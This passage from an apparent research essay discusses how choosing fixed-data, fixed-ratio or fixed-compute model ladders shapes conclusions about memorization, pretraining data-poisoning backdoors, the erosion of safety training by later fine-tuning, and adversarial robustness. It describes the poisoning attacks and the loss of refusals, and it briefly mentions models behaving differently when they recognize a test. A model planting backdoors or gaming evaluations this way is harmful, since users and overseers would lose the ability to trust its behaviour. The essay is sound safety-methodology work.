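| 600 million | 6 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens | 24 billion tokens |
| 2 billion | 20 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens |
| 7 billion | – | 140 billion tokens | – |
| 13 billion | – | 260 billion tokens | – |

They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

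The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. In the successful attacks, the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times their 0.00016% share for the 13-billion-parameter model.

### The cancellation problem

Training data grows in proportion to size across the four models at 20 tokens per parameter, so on its own their flat result describes only the combined effect of size and data. Larger models might be easier to poison, for example because they need fewer examples to learn, while more clean text might dilute the poison. If these two effects were about equally strong, the required number of poisoned documents would stay constant even though neither effect was small.

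Suppose that a tenfold larger model needs half as many poisoned documents when the data stays the same, and that ten times more clean data doubles the number needed. The two effects would cancel across models that are all trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a count that works for the smallest model would work for every size. But a small model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would be harder to poison, and a large model trained on relatively little text would be easier. Developers now overtrain most small models, so it matters in practice whether model size and data have no effect or have effects that cancel.

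Earlier research on fine-tuning had found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that their results are compatible with that finding if clean data weakens the attack at least slightly.

The runs with half and double the data address the problem by changing the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. The attack with 250 documents succeeded in these runs too. The runs also allow a comparison of model sizes at nearly constant data, because the 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data on 20 billion. Doing these runs only at the two smallest sizes saved compute.

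### How much dilution the experiment could have missed

The experiment shows only that the number of documents needed is between 100 and 250. That number could therefore differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between two sets of training conditions without changing the pattern of successes and failures.

If the number of poisoned documents needed grew in proportion to the clean data, it would quadruple between the half-data and double-data runs. The range from 100 to 250 is too narrow for that, so the results rule out proportional dilution at the two small sizes. They don't rule out weaker growth, such as roughly D^0.66, which is a factor of 2.5 for four times more data.

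Across all the models trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, data grows about 22-fold, so dilution of that strength would raise the number of poisoned documents needed almost eightfold. The observed numbers differ by at most a factor of 2.5, so larger models would have to be more susceptible to make up the difference. The pass-or-fail results are therefore compatible with greater susceptibility canceling much of the effect of dilution.

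The final perplexity scores don't help much either, since every run with 250 or more poisoned documents ended far above the threshold for success. The course of training is more informative. At any given fraction of a run, models with the same total number of poisoned documents have seen about the same number of them, however much clean text they train on. If clean text strongly diluted the poison, the attack should take hold proportionally later in the double-data runs. With 500 poisoned documents, it took hold at about the same point in every run. With 250, the timing was similar but varied more. This makes strong cancellation less likely, at least for the small models.

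Souly and colleagues also tested a larger model, Pythia 6.9B, using checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. They trained each on the same poisoned batches at the same learning rate, this time with a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The attack worked about equally well on all three. This test also covers a fourfold range of data, but all the clean text came before the poison, so it doesn't measure what happens when the two are mixed.

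The widest range of dataset sizes comes from fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. In formulas fitted to these data, the required number of poisoned examples rises extremely slowly with dataset size, although Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

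This is good evidence against the assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data. The evidence that clean pretraining text has no effect is weaker, because at any one model size the experiment covers only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Gemma 2 2B was trained on 760 tokens per parameter, far above that range.

### Why dilution affects memorization more

A fivefold increase in data visibly reduced memorization in Hubble, while a fourfold increase made little difference in the poisoning experiment. Part of the contrast may come from how close each measurement was to its maximum. Hubble included 4, 16 and 64 repeats, where scores could still rise or fall. By 256 repeats, membership inference was almost perfect for both Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the scores no longer reflected even a large difference in model size. In the poisoning experiment, the smallest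 successful number of poisoned documents was 250, and the attack was already far past its threshold with that many.

The two counts are not directly comparable, because Hubble repeated a single passage while the poisoning experiment used different documents that all taught the same response to a trigger. That difference may explain some of the contrast. To memorize a passage, a model has to store details that are useful for nothing else, whereas a backdoor is a simple rule that every poisoned document exemplifies. The small models in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* memorized backdoors more easily than noisy sequences, and had memorized all of the backdoors within five passes through the data.

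Clean text may also interfere less with a backdoor than with a memorized passage. Ordinary documents contain phrases similar to those in the passage but followed by different words, so training on them could overwrite what the model memorized. They almost never contain the backdoor's trigger, so they include few examples that contradict the learned response to it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

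The protection can't be complete, because backdoors also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack slowly became less reliable. Training separate models with different numbers of poisoned documents, between 100 and 250, would show whether clean text also has a small effect during ordinary pretraining.

### Poisoning studies from 2026

Three studies from 2026 complicate these findings, although none repeats the experiment by Souly and colleagues. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that, during fine-tuning, adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones can strengthen the effect of the poisoning. The model picked up the planted persona when the clean data was of the same kind as the poisoned data, but almost never when it was general instruction data. The number of clean tokens may therefore be too crude a measure of dilution.

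*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) varied the percentage of poisoned tokens in pretraining and measured the general damage to a model's predictions on clean text. The relation between poisoning and damage changed with model size and over the course of training, so a size trend measured at one checkpoint may look different at a later one.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model favours one entity over another after training on data that included planted comments. In a 65-million-parameter model, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens shifted this preference by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. The shift grew with the amount of poison across this range, without a sharp threshold like the one for the gibberish backdoor.

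At a given percentage of poisoned text, the shift was roughly the same in base models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A fixed percentage means more poisoned text as the training set grows, so this comparison differs from one with a fixed number of poisoned documents. The shift varied more with model size after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

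## How the length of pretraining changes the effect of safety training

Models memorize passages and acquire backdoors during pretraining. Most safety training comes afterwards, when a developer fine-tunes the base model to refuse harmful requests or resist attacks. Two base models of the same size can respond differently to identical fine-tuning if one was pretrained for longer. A comparison between models of different sizes can therefore reflect differences in pretraining length as well as size.

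Fine-tuning moves a model's parameters a short distance from where pretraining left them. By then a tiny move hardly changes the pretraining loss, so the damage from a larger one depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the model. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage as

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

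with the curvature taken in the direction of the move. Researchers call a model with high curvature sharp. Sharpness tends to grow during pretraining, so the same fine-tuning can do more damage to a model that has trained on more text. In tests on a 60-million-parameter model, the formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

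### OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for OLMo-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. One of their datasets was Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

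The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but the fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though that term overstates a loss of 2 or 3%.

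The effect also depended on the task. When the same checkpoints were trained to handle images, scores on the image tasks continued to rise with more pretraining, while scores on some text benchmarks fell.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. If the ratio alone determines when the decline starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at about 17 trillion tokens. The lack of a decline by 3 trillion tokens is therefore weak evidence that larger models are protected.

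Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B result also mixes the effect of more tokens with that of a falling learning rate, because all the checkpoints come from one training run.

### Small models trained from scratch

To remove that problem, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters. For a given amount of noise, perplexity on ordinary web text rose more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so more pretraining still gave lower perplexity after the noise was added. Past a certain number of tokens, more pretraining gave higher perplexity, and with stronger noise, this happened at a lower token count.

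Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Developers would normally tune the rate. A lower rate can limit the damage, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task. When the rate was tuned for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and its performance on the new task for two.

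Springer and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a two-layer linear network, a much simpler model that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise can disturb each learned feature, and for noise of size γ in a network of width d, the net change in loss from learning one more feature is at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

Once the next feature is weaker than 2dγ², learning it makes the noisy model worse. Every later feature is weaker still, so the decline continues. For fine-tuning, the damage from an extra feature is roughly the square of the change in its strength, so the damage exceeds the gain if fine-tuning more than doubles that strength. Penalizing large changes delays the decline, but the network then learns less of the new task. The proof that the decline is inevitable applies only to this simplified network, and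 only when the new task differs enough from the old one.

### More tokens or a lower learning rate

Later work supports the basic observation but disputes the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that forgetting after fine-tuning was greater in later checkpoints of several models. One was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining before lowering it. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall. Forgetting jumped at the same point, as quantization damage does in this model.

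Rofin and colleagues therefore attribute the increased sensitivity more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens, though they say their evidence can't prove causation. Their explanation doesn't fully account for the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, which all ended at a learning rate of zero but still became more sensitive as the token count grew. This may be because longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates. Lowering the rate over the same number of steps at every token count would test this.

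Watts and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Springer study, found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens under standard training, but that it also depended heavily on the training recipe. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, a method that steers training away from sharp regions of the loss surface reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also helped, even where they made the base model slightly worse.

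They repeated the comparison on models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, each trained on about 800 tokens per parameter. The special method helped more at the two larger sizes, so the problem probably doesn't fade with size at that ratio. They also applied the method during a final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion. Forgetting fell by 22 to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets, but not on a fourth, a collection of texts about music.

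*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning works better when the learning rate is never lowered during pretraining. Its experiments include 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the compute-optimal amount. *EvoLM* (2025) covers much lower ratios of tokens to parameters. In its 1-billion-parameter models, performance after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning levelled off as pretraining grew from 20 to 320 billion tokens, with signs of a possible decline.

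None of these studies is a clear failure to replicate. SmolLM3 comes closest, because more tokens had little visible effect for a long part of training, until the learning rate changed.

### What this means for fixed-data ladders

When models of different sizes are trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest is the most overtrained. Pythia 70M has about as many tokens per parameter as the most heavily trained 30-million-parameter model in the Springer experiments. If sensitivity rises with this ratio, the same fine-tuning will change the small models more. Safety training could then reduce their general ability more, and later fine-tuning could undo the safety training more easily.

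If larger Pythia models keep their safety training better, the ratio of training tokens to parameters might therefore be part of the reason. If larger models instead lose it more easily, the ratio could be making that trend look weaker than it is. This is an inference, because the experiments above mostly measured general ability, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

The learning rate could have the opposite effect in Pythia, where the peak rate falls as the models get larger. Watts and colleagues found that lower peak rates increased forgetting at one model size. Larger models usually need lower rates, so it isn't clear how far that result applies across sizes.

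Researchers could test this inference by giving identical safety training to models of two sizes, each pretrained at two ratios, and then fine-tuning all four on an unrelated task. If the ratio explains the trend, a small model and a large one with equal ratios should keep about the same amount of safety training. Researchers could start with the standard Hubble models, which come in two sizes and were trained on two amounts of data. Their ratios only go up to 417, so a null result wouldn't rule out an effect at the higher ratios of the smallest Pythia models.

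The test has to measure safety after the later fine-tuning as well as before it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) mixed different amounts of music-related text into the pretraining of 135-million-parameter models, then trained all of them on that text until they stopped improving. The models performed almost equally well at this point, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, those that had seen more music text during pretraining retained more of what they had learned from it.

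### Rebound after safety training

Ji, Wang and colleagues directly measured the loss of safety training in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of the output. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster when the negative training began, which Ji and colleagues call rebound.

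They then looked at size and pretraining data in separate experiments:

| What varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Faster initial fall in larger models |
| Pretraining data | TinyLlama after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens | Faster initial fall with more data |

No experiment tests each model size at several amounts of pretraining data. The size experiment uses released Qwen models, so its results also reflect any differences in their training data. The data experiment covers only one model size and a 1.5-fold range of tokens, and its checkpoints may also differ in learning rate.

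Taken at face value, the results show rebound increasing with both model size and the amount of pretraining data. Rebound would therefore grow faster with model size when tokens per parameter are held fixed than when the amount of data is. The results also count against the idea that rebound depends only on tokens per parameter. If a higher ratio increased rebound, larger models trained on the same data should rebound less, but the larger Qwen models rebounded more. However, this argument combines results from two model families, and a model that starts with a higher safety score can also drop further.

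Ji and colleagues explain rebound by comparing datasets to springs, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. In their account, a model loses what it learned from a small safety dataset before it loses what it learned in pretraining. More pretraining data should then make pretrained behaviour harder to dislodge, but Springer and colleagues found that it made pretrained abilities easier to damage. The fast initial fall is consistent with both the spring explanation and greater sensitivity, since a more sensitive model would also change quickly under unsafe training.

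### Adversarial training on Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how much compute it takes to make models resist attacks. The researchers turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their main attack searches for a short string of tokens that, when added to the text, makes the classifier give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attacked the model, added the attacked texts to its training data and trained it again.

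Before adversarial training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute overall, because each round used more.

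The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same amount of data, so the ratio falls from about 39,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest classifier to 26 in the largest. The saving in rounds was therefore measured with data held fixed, not with a fixed ratio. Robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues attribute part of this to the narrower range of sizes, but they also suspect that the family's pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens contributed. If they are right, the effect of size on robustness shrinks as data grows, but the two families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

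Some of their comparisons give each model adversarial training worth 0.001% of its pretraining compute. Every Pythia model therefore gets about the same number of training examples, because pretraining compute and compute per example both grow in proportion to parameter count. If the models were instead pretrained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the same rule would give a tenfold larger model ten times as many examples. Larger models could then look more robust just because they had more safety training.

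### Canale's measure of safety cost

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, turns this kind of comparison into a general measure. The "alignment burden" for each risk is the effort a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and Canale models it as proportional to N^α. Canale then compares this burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, safety takes a smaller share of the budget as N grows, and "scaling helps". If α is 1, the share stays constant, and if α is above 1, the share grows.

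Canale used a preregistered method to reanalyse the adversarial-training data for eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10% grew with parameter count N as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This compute was about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size and 0.03% at the largest.

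The training recipe also changed with size, from 60 rounds for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which Canale says probably biases the exponent downwards. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the interval for the exponent from those models alone is −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to check for this bias.

In a second study, Canale trained small add-on adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated dispositions, meaning multiple-choice answers that favour things like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Both count as "scaling helps" under the registered rule, but neither is secure for larger models:

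- For false answers, the larger models started closer to the target. When the target was to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval too wide to classify.
- For dispositions, the exponent rose to 0.71 when the fit left out models below 3 billion parameters.

A replication on Qwen3 gave the same two verdicts, although the one for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

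### The threshold moves with the ladder

The right threshold for comparing safety cost with pretraining compute (6ND) is 1 on a fixed-data ladder, where compute grows in proportion to N. On a fixed-ratio ladder, D also grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N² and the threshold is 2. On a ladder of steepness g, where D grows as N^g, the threshold is 1 + g. Canale allows for these differences by setting the threshold to the exponent of whatever budget the researcher chooses.

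The last two columns below give the factor by which safety's share of pretraining compute changes for a tenfold rise in N.

| Ladder | Threshold | Cost grows as N^0.60 | Cost grows as N^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 1 | × 0.40 | × 3.2 |
| Fixed ratio | 2 | × 0.04 | × 0.32 |
| Fixed compute | 0 | × 4.0 | × 32 |

If the compute needed for safety training grows as model size to the power of 1.5, its share relative to pretraining compute rises with model size when every model trains on the same number of tokens, and falls when every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. A model of a given size needs the same amount of safety training compute in both cases. The share falls in the second case only because pretraining compute grows faster.

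The choice of threshold could change one of Canale's own verdicts. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views, the exponent in Qwen2.5 was 0.83 after extra runs at the largest size. The interval used for the verdict, 0.52 to 1.15, includes the threshold of 1, so Canale calls the result undetermined. With a threshold of 2, the whole interval would fall clearly below the threshold, and the verdict would be that scaling helps. The threshold of 1 matches Qwen2.5's pretraining compute only if Alibaba trained every size on the same number of tokens.

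In his protocol, Canale asks for a model family trained on the same data at every size, such as Pythia, and recommends repeating the analysis with training compute and a capability score in place of N. Using compute fixes the threshold at 1 on any ladder where compute varies, because the cost and the budget are then on the same scale.

The cost exponent can change with the ladder too, since extra pretraining data may make safety training easier or harder. If a and b are now the exponents of safety cost in N and D, the cost grows as N^(a + gb), and safety keeps pace when

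a + gb = 1 + g

The Pythia result gives a = 0.60. On a fixed-ratio ladder, safety would fall behind only if b were above 1.4, meaning that with ten times as much pretraining data, reaching the safety target would have to take about 25 times as much compute. Neither Howe and colleagues nor Canale varied pretraining data at a fixed model size, so b is unknown. For comparison, the data exponents for quantization damage and critical batch size were all close to 0.5 or lower.

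## Choosing what to hold constant

The compute needed for safety training can grow as fast as pretraining compute on one ladder and more slowly on another, so a researcher has to choose a ladder before interpreting the trend. The choice is easier after writing down the claim the study is meant to support. "Larger models leak more private text" is incomplete because it omits how the training data changes as the models grow.

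1. Write the conclusion as a full sentence, with a blank for the result. Include what happens to the training data when the model gets larger.
2. If the sentence is about what size does, fix whatever it leaves unchanged: the training tokens, the tokens per parameter or the compute.
3. If it predicts future models, fix none of these. Use the sizes and token counts that developers are moving towards.
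4. If it recommends one released model over another, test both as they are and drop any claim about why they differ.
5. If it contains "equally capable" or "at the same loss", check that the comparison doesn't remove part of the effect that the sentence is about.

### The same text in a larger model

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a larger model trained on its patient records would leak more of them. The set of records won't grow with the model, so the comparison should use a fixed-data ladder.

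In the Hubble experiments, the larger model memorized clearly more than the smaller one when both were trained on the same amount of data. When training data increased nearly in proportion to model size, the larger model memorized about as much as the smaller one, by one estimate. A researcher who used the second comparison would tell the hospital that size hardly matters.

### Size and data growing together

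A fixed-ratio ladder is the right choice for testing whether an attacker who plants 250 documents can still succeed as developers scale up both models and training sets. A fixed-data ladder leaves out the extra clean text that might dilute the poison, so attacks could appear to get easier with scale even if they don't in real training runs.

The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the training text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of web text, which they had filtered, deduplicated or rewritten in different ways. The optimal ratio varied by orders of magnitude between versions. Two series of models trained at 20 tokens per parameter can therefore be at very different distances from the optimum if their text differs.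 The ranking of the datasets also depended on whether the researchers fixed compute or data, so anyone comparing datasets needs to state which they held constant.

### Spending a budget

A company that can afford only one training run may have to choose between a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer. To find out which is less likely to memorize customers' letters, it needs a fixed-compute ladder. Memorization rises with model size and falls with the amount of training data, so the small model has the advantage on both counts. On a fixed-ratio ladder the two effects nearly cancel, so the choice would wrongly appear to make little difference.

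The company also has to decide whether its compute budget covers only pretraining or also answering questions. In a study of repeated sampling, Roberts and colleagues fixed both, giving every model 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10⁹ operations per token for answering. At roughly 2N operations per attempt, the answering budget allows 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters but only two by a model with 455 million. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model got at least one attempt right 49.9% of the time. The 455-million-parameter model, which was the best of the conventionally trained models, scored 27.3%. By the 6ND formula, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21.

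Repeated sampling matters for safety too. If a small model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 27 independent attempts is 24%. An evaluator who scores one answer per prompt could rank the small model as safer than a large one that gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time but answers only once. Evaluators comparing models at fixed compute should therefore state whether the budget includes running the models after training and, if it does, sample as many answers as users would.

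### Forecasting future models

Whether the next generation of open models will be easier to talk out of a refusal depends on how developers change N and D, and they don't have to follow any of the three simple ladders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analyzed models with downloadable weights in August 2025 (*Open-weight models*). It found that training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

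The largest dense Qwen models show how far a real series of released models can depart from a scaling ladder. The figures come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of releases up to July 2025.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 42 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
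| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 248 |

Size barely changed in ten months while data grew sixfold, which appears as a vertical line on the chart. In the earlier example, a behaviour rises by 4 points per tenfold increase in size and falls by 6 points per tenfold increase in data. A forecaster who multiplied the trend from any of the three ladders by the growth in size would predict almost no change between the first and last of these models, but the behaviour would fall by nearly 5 points.

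For mixture-of-experts models, the trend in tokens per parameter depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. From DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to Kimi K2 (July 2025), tokens per total parameter fell from 22 to 15.5, while tokens per active parameter rose from 400 to 484. A forecaster therefore needs to know which count the behaviour depends on. A forecast from N and D also assumes that post-training stays the same, an assumption unlikely to hold for a behaviour such as refusal.

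### Advising on released models

A school choosing between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B for a homework helper wants to know which gives pupils fewer dangerous answers. The right comparison uses both models as Google released them, with the system prompt and settings the school would use. Adjusting for the difference in training tokens would estimate the behavior of models the school can't get.

The test can support a claim like "Gemma 3 27B gave fewer dangerous answers than Gemma 3 4B", but not "larger models are safer", because the two models also differ in training data. If the school drew the broader conclusion, it might later pay for a larger model from another developer and get no benefit.

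### Matching on pretraining loss

A researcher can also hold pretraining loss constant by choosing a small and a large model that predict held-out text equally well, then test whether they still behave differently.

In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.22 after 1 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches the same loss after only 74 billion tokens. Matching models on loss therefore means training larger models on less data. In this example, a tenfold increase in size reduces the data by a factor of 13.5, slightly more than the factor of 10 at fixed compute.

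The best argument for matching on loss comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another, or on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the points lay close to a curve of the form

test loss ≈ K × (training loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

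where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses achievable on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. In practice they used loss on held-out text for the horizontal axis. They then changed one ingredient at a time, trained new models and checked whether the new points left the curve.

| Ingredient changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large |
| Tokenizer | Moderate |
| Architecture (Llama or Mamba, a very different design) | Small |
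| Model size, context length, optimizer settings | Negligible |

If a safety property behaved like these test losses, two models trained on the same data with the same loss would score alike on it regardless of size. A difference in their scores would suggest that size has an effect that better prediction doesn't explain. The large effect of pretraining data is also a reason not to match on loss across families, since models trained on different text can have equal loss on one dataset and quite different losses on another.

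But the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had at most 420 million parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, so they provide little evidence about heavily overtrained models. The study also measured loss rather than behaviour. One Mamba model never beat chance on two of the benchmarks, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve just as well. A safety score based on what a model writes could be much less regular.

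### Knowledge and reasoning at equal loss

Two models with equal loss on one text may still differ in skill at particular tasks. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. At each level, they found the model size with the lowest loss on factual questions and the size with the lowest loss on programming tasks, their stand-in for reasoning. The best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code.

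Part of this difference came from the training mix, which was 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues varied these shares widely at the smallest compute level. Raising the share of either kind of text increased the best model size for that skill, but when the shares were equal, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so models need more capacity to store them.

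The choice of held-out text matters for the same reason. With the standard mix at the smallest compute level, the model sizes that gave the lowest loss on web pages and on code differed by more than 30%. For some mixes the difference was almost 50%, and at the three largest compute levels it was still above 10%. Two models matched on web text may therefore not be matched on code.

This seems to contradict the finding that size has a negligible effect on the curves. If both losses were functions of a single training loss, they would reach their lowest point at the same model size. The two results can both be true, because loss changes so little near the optimum that a 30% disagreement about the best size could be invisible on a plot of thousands of checkpoints. Matching on loss is then a fair approximation for models of similar size, but riskier for a pair like the 1- and 10-billion-parameter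 models above, which are at opposite ends of the trade-off. The larger model of such a pair might do better on hazardous facts, and the smaller one on writing malicious code.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens each, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for any token. More experts always lowered the training loss. As the loss fell, scores rose on TriviaQA, a test of facts, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. But accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K rose and then fell, so some models with a lower loss were worse at mathematics.

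At the same training loss, models that used more experts per token also reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning on the GSM8K training questions nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the decline. A second set of models, trained mainly on code, showed a similar pattern on programming tests.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to tokens per parameter, since mathematics scores peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter. But every model was trained on the same 125 billion tokens, so 20 tokens per parameter always meant about 6 billion parameters. The experiment therefore can't show whether scores fell because the models had too little data per parameter or because they had too many parameters. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a larger corpus might move the optimum towards models with more experts. Whatever the cause, equal training loss doesn't imply equal reasoning,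 at least in mixture-of-experts models.

### Equal scores before further training

Some researchers match models on benchmark scores instead of loss. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that models with closely matched scores on several benchmarks can still differ in a way that matters for safety. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters and trained each copy on a different kind of text for 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the 49 billion the model had already been trained on. They then gave all six copies the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

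The copies now scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained them all on the same preference data, which rewarded helpful answers. Refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and by 24.0 in the copy that had finished on safety-related text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered refusal by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

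The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Two more copies were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, and the copy trained on the safety text last had a smaller drop in refusals on all three tests. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell by 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 for the other copy.

The experiment shows that models matched on scores can still differ in other ways. It doesn't show that size has an effect that scores miss, because all these models were the same size. If a developer gives the small models in a family a different final mix from the large ones, an effect of that mix could look like an effect of size in a score-matched comparison.

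The difference shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of training. It was 9.1 points after 49 billion earlier tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is uncertain because results varied a lot between seeds. Final stages in practice can be much longer than 500 million tokens. The final stage in Meta's tests of data quality was about 0.3% of a full run, which is within the range where Lu and colleagues saw an effect.

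### Conditioning on an intermediate cause

Matching models on loss could give the wrong answer even if loss captured every ability perfectly. Making a model larger lowers its loss, and the lower loss may in turn change the safety property. Loss would then be a mediator, a step through which size affects the property. Comparing only models with equal loss, called conditioning on loss, leaves out any effect that size has by making the model a better predictor.

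*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) lists controlling for a mediator among the standard mistakes in choosing control variables. Controlling for something the mediator affects is a partial version of the same mistake. Controlling for a capability score usually has this problem, because the score reflects the ability that size has improved. The problem can be worse in studies of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its benchmark score is partly a result of evaluation awareness, which is the outcome under study, and controlling for a result of the outcome also causes bias.

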